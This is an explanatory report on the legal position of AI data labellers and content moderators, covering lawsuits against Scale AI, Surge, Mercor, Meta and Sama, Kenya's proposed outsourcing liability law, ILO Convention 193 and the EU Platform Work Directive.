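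Unpaid tests are easy to document, but proving that Surge deliberately broke the law would require evidence of what its managers knew. Clarkson Law Firm calls misclassification "a business model" on its page *AI Taskers and Trainers Class Action Lawsuit*, where it presents itself as the workforce's representative. It is unclear how Surge has answered the suit or how far the case had advanced by late 2026.

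The plaintiffs in *Schuster v. Scale AI*, a case in a federal court in California, allege that their work caused psychological injury, including PTSD, depression and anxiety. They say they had to enter and monitor material about suicide, child sexual assault and violence, and that Scale gave them too little warning or support. Some describe hours-long conversations in which a model kept generating further questions about disturbing scenarios. The plaintiffs also claim "moral injury", the harm that can follow from acting against one's deeply held values. According to Workforce Bulletin, a blog by lawyers who advise employers, a win for the plaintiffs could lead to fuller warnings and more mental health care across the industry.

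The plaintiffs have to show that the work caused their symptoms, which is difficult without a record of their earlier health. They accuse Scale of negligence, but employees in California usually have to claim compensation for injuries at work through an insurance scheme and can't sue their employer for negligence. Arguing that labellers are employees can help them recover wages, but it could weaken a suit over trauma.

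Arbitration clauses, in which workers agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, are another obstacle in such cases. In October 2023, a federal judge in California enforced one against a contractor who had moderated TikTok videos for Telus. Scale disputes the claims about disturbing content, as it did the claims about wages. It is unclear whether the court in *Schuster* had ruled on any of these questions by late 2026.

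### Doctors, lawyers and programmers

As models improve, their mistakes become harder for a layperson to spot. One rater at a GlobalLogic subcontractor recognised that a model was wrong to recommend ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, but many raters would have missed the error. Developers therefore want doctors to check medical answers, lawyers to check contracts and programmers to check code.

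Expert work can pay several times the median in the union's survey. The payroll company Deel puts physicians' pay at $100 an hour, and Outlier has listed jobs for programmers and biologists at $30 to $50 an hour. Reliable figures for lawyers are harder to find. Unpaid tests and waiting can bring an expert's effective hourly pay well below these rates.

A degree doesn't guarantee expert work either. A rater with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had recruited biology specialists and then, apart from one task, given them the same work as everyone else. The rater called the hiring "predatory" because it took advantage of people whose degrees had little value in the job market. Another former Outlier worker, a business expert, said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down an answer. Managers advised the worker to submit more good work to raise the average instead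 of appealing.

Highly paid experts also face close monitoring. Mercor hires contractors to give feedback on AI models, and its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports that at least seven class actions followed a data breach at a third party. The exposed data included biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers, according to the OECD's AI incident entry *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The plaintiffs accuse Mercor of breaking privacy and labour laws in how it collected and shared the data and monitored the contractors. Screenshots are a particular risk for professionals, since a lawyer's screen may also show a client's documents.

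Some experts are helping to automate their own occupations. A Mercor worker in California described training a model to make hiring decisions as a recruiter would. In the union's survey, 36 per cent of respondents believed they were training AI to do their own jobs, and 52 per cent thought it would replace other people's jobs. One senior rater disagreed, citing projections that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates.

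So far, expert labelling seems to have grown alongside low-paid work without replacing it. Telus was still paying raters in the United States $12 to $14 an hour about two years after GlobalLogic began employing super raters. In 2026, platform workers in Egypt were still earning a little over a dollar an hour. No regular statistics track the amount of low-paid labelling, so a gradual decline could easily go unnoticed. Automation has probably removed some of it, and platforms have moved other tasks between countries, as Remotasks did when it left Kenya.

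Few of the people who lose such work can move into the new jobs, because qualifying as a physician, for example, takes years. Average pay in the industry can therefore be misleading. If a company employs 1,000 generalists at $15 an hour and adds 200 physicians at $100 for the same hours, its average wage nearly doubles to about $29, even though no generalist got a raise.

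## Kenyan lawsuits against Meta and its contractors

The question in Kenya is whether Meta, Sama's client, also owes anything to the staff Sama employed in Nairobi. Sama has never denied that it employed them, whereas the American misclassification suits are about whether labellers are employees at all.

Facebook content moderators brought most of these cases, but the cases also matter to data labellers, who are outsourced in the same way. Tech-ish reports that Sama began labelling data for Meta in 2017 and that its Nairobi office had added content moderation by 2019. If the courts hold Meta responsible for Sama's moderators, it will be hard to argue that a client is not also responsible for labellers who work for the same contractor on similar terms.

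### Motaung's claim and the dismissals of 2023

Daniel Motaung came from South Africa to moderate Facebook posts at Sama. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta on behalf of himself and other current and former moderators. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* lists allegations of human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support, union busting and violations of privacy and dignity. A month after the suit was filed, the companies asked the court to stop Motaung from speaking to the press, which they argued could prejudice the case. About 80 non-profit organisations publicly supported him.

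In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop doing content moderation. In March, 43 moderators filed a second case, and others later joined, bringing the total to more than 180. According to Reuters' *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over layoffs by contractor* (2024), they say they lost their jobs for organising a union and that Majorel, another Meta contractor, then blacklisted them. Many had come from other African countries and depended on the job for their work permits. The group asked the court to order their reinstatement and compensation and to declare their secrecy agreements invalid.

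No court has yet decided whether the main allegations in the two cases are true. The companies dispute them in the arguments recorded in Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024) and in statements reported in Bizcommunity's *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court*.

| Allegation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Meta was the moderators' real employer | Meta: their contracts were with Sama, and Meta had no say in hiring or redundancies |
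| The redundancies were a sham to punish organisers | Sama: it abolished every moderation job because it was leaving that business, and held consultation meetings first |
| Majorel refused to hire people from Sama | Majorel: it set its own criteria, and had already recruited and begun training other staff |
| The work caused mental illness and the support was inadequate | Sama: it provided mental health services. Meta: it requires "industry-leading" conditions from its partners |

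Sama's exit from moderation would explain why it dismissed everyone, organisers or not, but not why experienced moderators failed to get the same work at Majorel, if that is what happened.

Reports of how much money the moderators want are unreliable. AP reports that the moderators in the second case want $1.6 billion, and HapaKenya (2026) gives a similar figure, which would be more than $8 million each. But Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that the moderators were seeking one million shillings each, a little under $8,000. Nothias connects the 1.6 billion figure with a separate case, in which victims of online hatred during Ethiopia's civil war want Meta to set up a compensation fund. The news reports have probably mixed up the two cases.

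### Whether Kenyan courts can try Meta

Meta first argued that the cases against it did not belong in Kenya. It said its two companies in the suit were foreign and, in the words of Nation, "neither resident nor trading in Kenya". Kenya's constitution therefore did not bind them, it said, and they could not have violated the moderators' rights under it. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, replied that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users, earned money from them and paid Kenya's digital services tax.

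In February 2023 the Employment and Labour Relations Court refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case. The victory was limited, because Motaung still needed permission to serve court papers on a company abroad. The judge let him seek it instead of dismissing the claim, and he got it in January 2024. In the larger case, another judge rejected similar objections from Meta in April 2023.

On 2 June 2023, a third judge went much further, finding that Meta was the moderators' "primary or principal" employer and that Sama was its "agent, foreman, manager or factor". In his view, the moderators worked in a digital workspace Meta provided, under rules it imposed. Meta's software measured their performance, and Meta used the results to calculate their pay. Sama recruited and trained them, supplied the office and acted as a personnel department.

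Sama told the court that its own managers tracked the work. The judge had little evidence to settle the matter because none of the companies had produced the outsourcing contract between Meta and Sama, and he excluded Meta's sworn statement because of defects in its form. He also examined a moderator's offer letter, which did not name an employer. Meta's lawyer later said that the moderators' contracts explicitly named Sama, but those contracts may be separate documents from the offer letter.

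The judge ordered the companies to suspend the redundancies, extend expiring contracts and replace "wellness counselling" with proper psychiatric care until the trial. He also barred Meta from giving the moderators' work to Majorel unless the moderators kept their jobs on terms at least as good.

Meta agreed to confidential settlement talks that August, with Kenya's former chief justice Willy Mutunga due to mediate. The parties had 21 days to settle, but the talks failed. Mutemi accused the companies of repeatedly asking for extensions to buy time, which outsiders can't check because the talks were confidential. In December the court declined to find Meta in contempt but gave the moderators 45 days to amend their application. It also said it would give the case priority if the parties did not settle, according to The Star's *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023).

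The director of Foxglove, a British group that supports the moderators, at the time called the June ruling their most important win because Meta could "no longer hide behind outsourcers", and the ruling lasted another nine months.

### The two appeal judgments of September 2024

On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal issued two judgments with very different results for the moderators. One rejected Meta's attempts to have the claims against it thrown out. News reports such as DW's *Meta could face trial in Kenya for firing content moderators* (2024) led with this judgment.

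The other judgment set aside the entire June 2023 ruling, including the finding that Meta was the principal employer. *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (Muthoni, 2024) was one of the few sources to report this judgment. Nothias's 2026 overview still cites the "true employer" finding without mentioning that it was set aside.

The judgments are consistent. Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024) explains that whether Meta does business in Kenya, and whether it employed the moderators, are questions of fact that need a full trial. Meta therefore could not end the case early by asserting that it was not the employer, and a judge could not declare before the trial that it was.

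Kenyan courts can protect people while a case is pending. The judge should consider only whether the claimants have a good initial case and whether they would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. If doubt remains, the judge considers which side would suffer more from the order. An order that compels a company to do something new, such as paying for psychiatric care, requires a stronger case than one that keeps things as they are. According to Sama, the moderators had filed a single medical report, for insomnia. More than 140 moderators were later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

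Interim orders can also hurt people outside the dispute. Majorel said that the orders had kept it from moderating content and that it had therefore dismissed more than 200 of its own staff in December 2023. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether this was true, but the moderators lost all their temporary protection and have been waiting for a trial ever since. The labour court was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings without setting a new date. Capital News' *Court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta* (2026) reports that the moderators were considering appealing to the chief justice to speed up the cases.

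Thirty former moderators brought another claim in 2026, for 3.6 billion shillings. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that one of them, codenamed MAE, accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who did not comply. The claim comes to 120 million shillings each, 120 times what Majorel's lawyer said each moderator wanted in the earlier case, but it does not indicate what a court might award.

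Sama's office also played a part in the Ethiopian case, which concerns hate speech rather than working conditions. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the High Court accepted jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the victims sued. Outsourcing to Kenya therefore exposed Meta to a Kenyan lawsuit even from people who had never worked there. The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026 for a hearing on new evidence.

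### How a worker can end up with nobody to pay

A client such as Meta decides what the work is, writes the rules for judging a post or labelling an image, and often supplies the software. But the contractor signs the employment contracts, and a contract normally binds only those who sign it. A worker with a complaint about pay or dismissal therefore starts with a claim against the contractor alone.

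The moderators have tried several arguments for holding Meta, the client, liable. One is that Meta was in fact their employer, whatever the contract says, because it controlled the work. Another relies on Kenya's workplace safety law, which the judge in 2023 read as placing duties on the owner of a workplace, including a digital one. Mutemi added that a company can violate the constitutional rights of people under its control even if it has no contract with them. She cited a 2005 appeal decision, which she said prevents a company that assigns and supervises outsourced work from escaping liability when the work harms someone.

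Meta can reasonably answer some of these claims by arguing that directing a contractor's work does not in itself make it the workers' employer, just as a bakery does not employ its cleaning firm's staff because it decides which floors they wash. Majorel's lawyer made a similar point when he said that the court did not need to infer an employment relationship with Meta, since Sama had already accepted that it was the employer. This argument is much weaker if the client also times each task and calculates each person's pay, so the trial has to establish which company did these things.

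If the moderators win, how much the ruling helps labellers may depend on how much control the client has over their work. Labellers who work in the client's own software and under its targets could rely on the ruling directly. That would be harder for the Sama staff who read toxic text for OpenAI, because OpenAI says it left their targets and pay to Sama.

If all these arguments fail, the worker can claim only against the contractor, which may own little apart from computers and office furniture. Most of its income comes from clients who can leave. Suppose a court ordered a contractor in liquidation to pay 185 moderators one million shillings each. If the contractor had 185 million shillings left, owed another 740 million to banks, landlords and suppliers, and all the debts ranked equally, it could pay a fifth of each debt. Each moderator would get 200,000 shillings, or around $1,500.

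According to ICCR, 97 Kenyan workers wrote to President Biden in 2024 to ask that American courts hold American technology companies accountable for breaches of labour and human rights abroad. A claim against Meta could then be heard in its home country, but the workers would still have to show that Meta owed them a duty.

### Sama's liquidation

On 9 November 2026, Perrigo reported that Sama was winding down its operations and selling its assets. In a letter to its creditors, the company gave lawsuits as the reason.

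The lawsuits probably don't fully explain what happened to Sama. It had already lost its Meta contract in April, and no court was known to have ordered it to compensate the moderators. But defending several cases for years is expensive, and a company facing claims this large may struggle to attract clients or lenders. Sama might have survived either the lawsuits or the loss of Meta's business alone.

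The moderators' claims against Sama are now worth less, perhaps much less. Chambers' *Insolvency 2025* (2025) describes how a liquidator in Kenya divides a company's assets among its creditors. Sama has its headquarters in San Francisco and employed the moderators through a Kenyan company, so different rules may apply to different parts of the business. Many countries give some unpaid wages priority over other debts, but usually not damages for trauma. The moderators' claims are also harder to value than an unpaid invoice because no court has ruled on them.

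Meta remains in the cases despite Sama's liquidation. Whether Meta is responsible is still undecided, and the question now matters far more because Meta could pay any likely award in full. Majorel is also a defendant, but the claim against it mainly concerns its refusal to hire people, not what happened to them at Sama.

The Oversight Lab, an African organisation that campaigns on technology and human rights, has called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It argues that the present outsourcing model leaves workers seeking redress from a contractor while another company benefits (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). Sama's closure supports that argument, but it also gives the government some reason to worry about jobs, because Sama's remaining staff lose theirs whoever is to blame.

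### The bill on outsourcing companies' liability

In November 2024, two months after Meta lost its appeal, Senate Majority Leader Aaron Cheruiyot introduced the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill. Clause 10 would make outsourcing companies solely liable for claims by the technology workers they engage. According to Radio Generation's *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms' immunity law*, the workers object that the clause would apply even when the client supplies the tools, manages the operation and benefits from the labour.

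Workers can already sue the contractor that employs them, as Motaung did. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents the bill as a way to make contractors accountable, but the clause would add little to workers' existing right and would stop them from suing the client.

President William Ruto described the bill differently at a town hall in December 2024. According to TIME, he spoke of the trouble the lawsuits had caused Sama and promised that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". He said the law had already changed, which it had not. He also seems to have misunderstood whom the bill protects, since Clause 10 would leave a contractor like Sama to face every claim alone.

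Cheruiyot defends the bill as a way to attract investment. Kenyans.co.ke quotes him as saying that the trade ministry had collected proposals for making Kenya more attractive from businesses in various industries. The Standard's *Fury erupts over Bill silencing tech workers' rights* reports that he also maintains workers would keep the protection of Kenyan labour law. This is true of their rights against the contractor.

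Moderators and labellers have opposed the bill together. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, appeared with Mutemi and a moderators' representative at a press conference against it in August 2025, shown in Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*. The next month, technology workers challenged the bill in the High Court. They allege that Meta and Sama lobbied for it after losing the appeal (Nderi, 2025, *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*). Cheruiyot has confirmed that businesses asked for changes to the law, but not that Meta was one of them.

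The Senate has passed the bill and is opposing the court challenge to it. The workers noted in their petition that the National Assembly had not yet considered the bill, and there is no sign that it has since become law. New laws usually apply only to later events, so the bill would probably not end the existing cases even if it became law.

The government badly wants outsourcing jobs, and Gathimba argues that it has in effect taken Meta's side. Its concern about jobs is serious, because the Nairobi trial found real gains from work at Sama, and a client that fears lawsuits can send its labelling to another country. HapaKenya mentions speculation that Meta left in April because of a privacy investigation into its smart glasses, which Kenya's data protection commissioner had confirmed on 31 March 2026. If so, protection from employment claims would not have stopped Meta from leaving.

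Clause 10 is a poor way to protect the jobs. It would direct all future claims at outsourcing companies, and Sama blames lawsuits for its collapse. A contractor would have to insure itself against harm from work it did not design, or charge clients more to cover the risk. If it did neither, an injured labeller could win in court and collect almost nothing. A law that made clients pay when contractors could not would also raise the cost of hiring in Kenya, but only in proportion to the compensation that contractors left unpaid.

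### Using European data law to recover work records

Workers need documents to prove who controlled their work, but many moderators never received a copy of what they had signed. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped moderators in Kenya and Nigeria obtain such records under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European privacy law that noyb is using against Scale AI.

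Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The organisation has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. An employment contract contains data about the person who signed it, so a moderator can ask for a copy without suing or persuading a manager to help.

The European regulation can apply to a worker in Nairobi because it covers organisations established in the European Union, wherever the people whose data they process live. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that it also covers companies that move personal data into or out of the EU. A contractor with a European parent company or office would find it hard to avoid a worker's request. A contractor with neither could dispute this broader reading, and an African worker would then need a European regulator or court to take up the matter.

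The researchers present four cases in which the companies handed over employment contracts and non-disclosure agreements that the workers had never been given. The contracts withheld the content of the work from the workers, who also lacked a clear description of their tasks. These documents are stronger evidence than a worker's memory of something signed years earlier, because they come from the employers' own files. They also support what women in India say about vague job titles, although four cases can't show how common such contracts are.

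Five of the seven researchers belong to the African Content Moderators Union, so the study is not neutral about the companies. That matters less than it would in a survey, because a contract's wording does not depend on who requests it. The choice of cases may still favour people with grievances. The companies also disagreed about what counts as personal data, and some workers received more data than others.

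In the Kenyan cases, a moderator can use a data request to get their contract, and perhaps the performance scores that a client's software recorded. The request would not normally produce the agreement between Meta and Sama, because that agreement is about the two companies rather than any worker. The judge in 2023 needed that agreement most, and a court would have to order the companies to disclose it. Workers who want their records from Sama have reason to ask soon, because a company in liquidation will eventually have no staff to answer.

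## The 2026 treaty on platform work and the European directive

Kenya's courts have spent more than four years on the moderators' cases without deciding whether a client owes anything to its contractor's workers. A treaty could settle some questions like this in advance. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization, a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards, adopted Convention 193, the first binding international standard for platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions.

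These are the votes of individual delegates, and a country can send two from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers. The New Zealand union federation NZCTU says only the governments of New Zealand and the United States voted against the convention, so at least four of the eight votes against came from other delegates, most likely employers. Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* (2026) lists China, Japan, Germany, France and South Africa among the governments in favour. India, a major centre of data labelling, abstained.

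### Whom the convention covers

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a digital labour platform as a business that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at a customer's request. The work can be done online or in a particular place, and anyone who does it counts as a platform worker, whether employed or self-employed. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists data labelling and content moderation among the kinds of work covered.

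In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, the labour lawyer De Stefano (2026) concludes from the negotiating record that the convention's definition of a platform excludes simple job boards. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. A platform like Remotasks, which priced, allocated and checked tasks, clearly meets the definition.

An outsourcing company with workers in an office is harder to classify. It may count as a platform if software assigns the items and times each one, but may not if supervisors assign the work. If the client's own software runs the work, the client could also be the platform, which would make the outsourcing company an "intermediary", a business that supplies platform workers under a contract or through a chain of subcontractors.

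Countries may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if including them would cause serious problems. They must first consult employers and unions and then explain the exclusion to the ILO.

### Rights for every platform worker and rights for employees

| Subject | Every platform worker | Where employment status matters |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rights | Freedom to organise and bargain collectively; no forced labour, child labour or discrimination | No difference |
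| Pay | Whatever is owed, on time and in full, with clear information about deductions | Employees also get any applicable minimum wage, and compensation for expenses under national rules |
| Safety | Prevention of work-related illness and injury; a right to leave serious and imminent danger | Countries may take status into account when they assign responsibilities |
| Social security | Access to it | On terms at least as good as those of other workers with the same status |
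| Automated decisions | Information in advance; explanations and reviews on request | Countries may take status into account for explanations and reviews |
| Account closure | No closure or suspension on discriminatory or unlawful grounds | No difference |
| Personal data | A right to request access, correction and deletion | No difference |

The rule on pay covers only money already owed under national law, a collective agreement or the worker's contract. Many labelling contracts promise payment only for accepted tasks, as the Remotasks terms did, so the platform may owe nothing for rejected tasks, waiting time or unpaid tests. The rule would help labellers whose platform accepted their work and then failed to pay, but it does little about the unpaid hours and rejections that can cut effective hourly pay by more than half.

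The convention only requires governments to consider a minimum wage for self-employed workers, so misclassification matters a great deal. It requires countries to classify workers correctly, guided mainly by the facts of the work and the pay. Dawn overstates this requirement when it reports that platforms can no longer classify workers as contractors to avoid the minimum wage. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains that the convention does not impose a particular status.

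De Stefano argues that online workers should be able to stop looking at harmful content without a penalty. This right would be valuable to the women in India who review child abuse material. But it applies only when the danger is imminent and serious, and psychological injury often builds up over weeks, so a company could reply that no single video poses such a danger. The separate duty to prevent occupational disease is a better basis for limits on exposure, since it doesn't depend on an emergency. Countries must divide responsibility for that duty among public authorities, platforms, workers and "other relevant actors", a phrase broad enough to include clients.

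Before workers start, platforms must tell them which automated systems will monitor them, evaluate them or make decisions about their work. If a system makes a significant decision that harms a worker's access to work or working arrangements, the worker can ask for a written explanation. Workers can also request a review when a system withholds money owed to them, or suspends or closes their account.

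The convention requires "appropriate human involvement" in this process. De Stefano takes that to mean a person who can examine the facts and reverse the decision. In Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*, Sangam Tripathy, who advises a federation of Indian app-based transport workers, objects that the negotiators replaced a clear requirement for human review with this vaguer phrase. A country that wants real reviews can rely on De Stefano's reading, but the wording also allows countries to require much less.

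Many rejections would fall outside these rules. The rules do not apply when a client rejects work by hand, and a platform could argue that rejecting one ten-cent task is not a significant decision. Banning a worker from a whole project would probably count as significant.

Information also helps only if someone can use it. Bot Populi's *Can the New ILO Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy*, written from a union's perspective, reports that Spain already requires employers to disclose how their algorithms work, but that unions and labour inspectors there lack the expertise to make full use of the law.

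The convention bans unlawful account closures but doesn't require platforms to justify each closure, although Tripathy believes it does. De Stefano thinks an arbitrary closure could be unlawful under general principles such as good faith, and that cutting off a worker's tasks without formally closing the account could count as suspension. Oskarina Fuentes, whom Appen suspended because of an administrative error, would probably have gained more from a prompt review than from this ban, since a mistake isn't necessarily unlawful.

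### Three workers under the convention

The following workers are invented, but their circumstances resemble documented cases.

Ana labels data in Venezuela for a Californian platform that treats her as self-employed. In one week she submits 400 tasks at $0.10 each, and the software accepts 340 of them. She spends 40 hours at her computer, including ten hours waiting for tasks, so her $34 comes to 85 cents an hour. The software then suspends her account before she can withdraw the money.

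If Venezuela ratified the convention, it would have to make sure Ana could collect the $34, get an explanation for the suspension and ask for a review. She could also join other labellers in protesting about pay. A threat like Scale's in North Africa, to ban people for "revolutions and protests", would be very hard to reconcile with her freedom to organise.

She would probably still not be paid for the 60 rejected tasks or the ten hours of waiting. Even if a court found that she was an employee, the minimum wage might not help, since workers said it was about $1 a month in 2021.

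Enforcement would be difficult too. Countries must apply the convention to platforms operating in their territory and to people working there, so Ana would be covered. But a Venezuelan inspector has little power over a company whose office and bank accounts are in California. Under the convention, the law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" govern the worker's terms, with the contract also taken into account. Tripathy fears that platforms will use this wording to avoid local law. De Stefano replies that a contract clause sending a worker to a distant court would conflict with the right to an accessible remedy, because the case could easily cost more than the money at stake. That is a good argument to put to a court in Caracas, but a Californian court would not have to accept it unless the United States was also bound by the convention. The platform could also stop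 offering work in Venezuela, as Remotasks did in Kenya.

Brian labels video in an office in Nairobi. A contractor pays him a monthly salary, and the software he uses belongs to an American client. The software times every item, and he loses his bonus after it scores him as too slow.

Brian is an employee, so Kenyan labour law already protects him. If Kenya ratified the treaty, it would have to decide which duties belong to the platform and which to the intermediary. Ratification could also give Brian the right to information about the scoring system and an explanation of the lost bonus, but only if the contractor or the client counted as a platform. A law in New South Wales that Bot Populi describes avoids this problem by covering the safety risks of digital work systems for all workers, whoever employs them.

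Brian would still have no guaranteed claim against the client if the contractor went bankrupt. The convention requires countries to divide responsibilities in a way that ensures compliance, but it does not make platforms pay an intermediary's debts. Kenya's government might even argue that its proposed law, which would make outsourcing companies solely liable, meets this requirement. The best reply would be that placing a duty on a company with no money doesn't ensure compliance. The convention also doesn't require longer notice when a client leaves, which Sama's staff badly needed in April 2026.

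Rana, a Syrian refugee in Lebanon without a work permit, sorts images for a platform through a local charity. She should receive €140 for a project, but the charity pays two months late and keeps a quarter for bank charges and administration, leaving her €105.

The convention covers informal work, so Rana's lack of a permit would not by itself exclude her. If Lebanon ratified the convention, it would have to protect refugees from abuse during recruitment and work, and ensure that Rana was paid promptly. The charity could deduct the €35 only if national law or a collective agreement allowed it.

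None of this would give Rana a work permit or a bank account. A court might also decide that her contract was invalid without a permit, and it is unclear how much the charity would then owe her. De Stefano points out that migrants and refugees may not complain because they fear retaliation. Lebanon could reduce that fear by barring labour inspectors from passing complainants' names to the immigration authorities, but the convention does not expressly require this. Permission to work would probably help Rana more than any of the rights in the table.

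### Why employers accepted the text and some unionists call it weak

In 2025, the negotiators agreed to draft a binding convention by 1,480 weighted votes to 1,064, according to CICOPA's *Is this a giant leap in the making*. The majority was far larger a year later, partly because employers had won concessions in the meantime.

Employers mainly wanted to protect self-employment. A representative of USCIB, an American business federation, led the negotiations for global business. USCIB (2026) supports the final text because it recognises self-employed workers and lets each country decide how to classify workers. The negotiators rejected a general presumption that platform workers are employees. USCIB also welcomes the protection of commercially sensitive information.

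In Chambers' *Shaping the future of work*, an adviser to Britain's employer delegation writes that committing businesses to a minimum wage for self-employed entrepreneurs would not have worked. This is reasonable for a translator who sets her own prices and can charge more for difficult work, but much less convincing for Ana, who can only accept ten cents a task or turn the work down. A minimum rate limited to people who cannot negotiate their price would have met most of the employers' concern.

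The American government's delegate, Lorenzo Riboni, objected to binding rules for a fast-changing part of the economy, and warned that overly rigid rules "hinder innovation and harm workers that they intend to help". The objection has some force, because a country that ratifies the convention can't withdraw until ten years after it first takes effect. But the text prescribes few specific methods. Many of its articles require only "appropriate measures", and countries can use laws, collective agreements or court decisions to carry them out.

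Tripathy argues that the text leaves governments too much freedom. He objects to the lack of a minimum wage and to the final wording on classification, under which countries classify workers "mainly" by the facts, "among other elements". Workers had wanted "primarily". He expects platforms to use the extra words to deny that they employ anyone. De Stefano thinks the same words allow a country to presume employment when some of the evidence supports it. Both readings are possible, so the result will depend on the country.

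Such disputes may be harder to resolve because courts will have few records of what the parties meant. De Stefano reports that the employers' and workers' spokespersons settled several of the most contested articles in private, including those on automated decisions, account closure and the governing law. In its closing statement to the committee, *ILC114* (2026), the European Union supported the convention but regretted this procedure.

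### Ratification and the unfinished recommendation

The convention will take effect 12 months after the ILO registers a second ratification, and only in countries that have ratified it. Countries that ratify later will be bound 12 months after their own ratification. The convention cannot bind any country before June 2027, even if two countries ratified it on the day of the vote. It is unclear whether any country had ratified it by early December 2026. The ILO's 2019 convention on violence and harassment at work took a year to get its first two ratifications.

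European countries are more likely to ratify the treaty than the United States, which, as Dawn notes, has often declined to ratify ILO conventions. This is a serious limitation for labellers because many clients and platforms are American.

The ILO had also planned a recommendation, a non-binding guide to putting the convention into practice, but the negotiators ran out of time. Tripathy expects it to return for adoption in two or three years. Bot Populi calls for it to specify what an explanation of an automated decision must contain and how inspectors can examine the systems. It could also help labellers by saying that platforms should pay for tests and for correct work that their software rejects. Until then, each country has to work out these details itself.

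### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union had already gone further than the convention with its Platform Work Directive, which it adopted in 2024. Member states were given until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

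The directive contains the presumption of employment that employers kept out of the convention. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status* explains that the law must presume an employment relationship when the facts indicate control and direction by the platform. The platform then has to prove otherwise. If a labeller in Milan showed that a platform fixed the price of every task, timed her work and took screenshots of it, the platform would have to prove that she was self-employed. California's ABC test is stricter because it presumes employment from the start.

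The presumption of employment may vary widely between countries. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* criticises the directive for requiring a presumption without giving useful instructions on its contents. A labeller in Italy and one in Slovakia who do the same tasks for the same platform could therefore have different employment statuses.

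The directive's rules on algorithmic management also protect self-employed people. Platforms must explain which automated systems they use, and only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. Under the convention, software can close an account, and the worker then has to ask for a review. A worker who challenges a decision under the directive is entitled to a written reply within two weeks. The directive also bars platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state and from collecting data while the person is not working. Such rules would help Outlier's workers in Europe, who say its trackers record their keystrokes and mouse movements.

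Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, four of the 27 member states, met the deadline to implement the directive. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers an employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Unions warn that some countries plan to use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026).

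Of the four countries where noyb filed its complaints about Outlier, only Italy had met the deadline. Governments that missed it risk fines, but a worker in Austria, France or the Netherlands generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts there can only interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

The main obstacle for labellers outside the EU is that the directive applies only to platform work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based. A German platform therefore need not follow it for a labeller in Caracas or Nairobi. European data protection law has a wider reach, and moderators in Kenya and Nigeria have used it to get copies of their contracts.

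The directive could indirectly help labellers outside the EU if a platform found it simpler to use the same procedures for everyone. But it also makes labellers in Europe more expensive than those elsewhere, which gives platforms a reason to move tasks that don't require a European language or local knowledge. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes a requirement to declare work in the country where it takes place. This requirement will help inspectors find platform work within the EU but not beyond it.

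### What European supply-chain law would add

Another EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their own operations and among their suppliers, including those outside Europe, and to try to prevent or end them. These duties cover suppliers who contribute to the development of a product or service, which should include people who label data for a chatbot.

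This law could fill one of the largest gaps in Convention 193, which sets duties for platforms and intermediaries but none specifically for their clients. It also covers pay more broadly. The abuses it lists include denying employees an adequate living wage and self-employed workers an adequate living income, so Ana's 85 cents an hour could count as an abuse even if her platform had paid everything it owed. A client may have to change its purchasing practices, for example by paying a contractor enough to cover decent wages and counselling.

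The EU agreed to narrow the law in December 2025, before it had applied to any company:

| | Original law | After the narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion |
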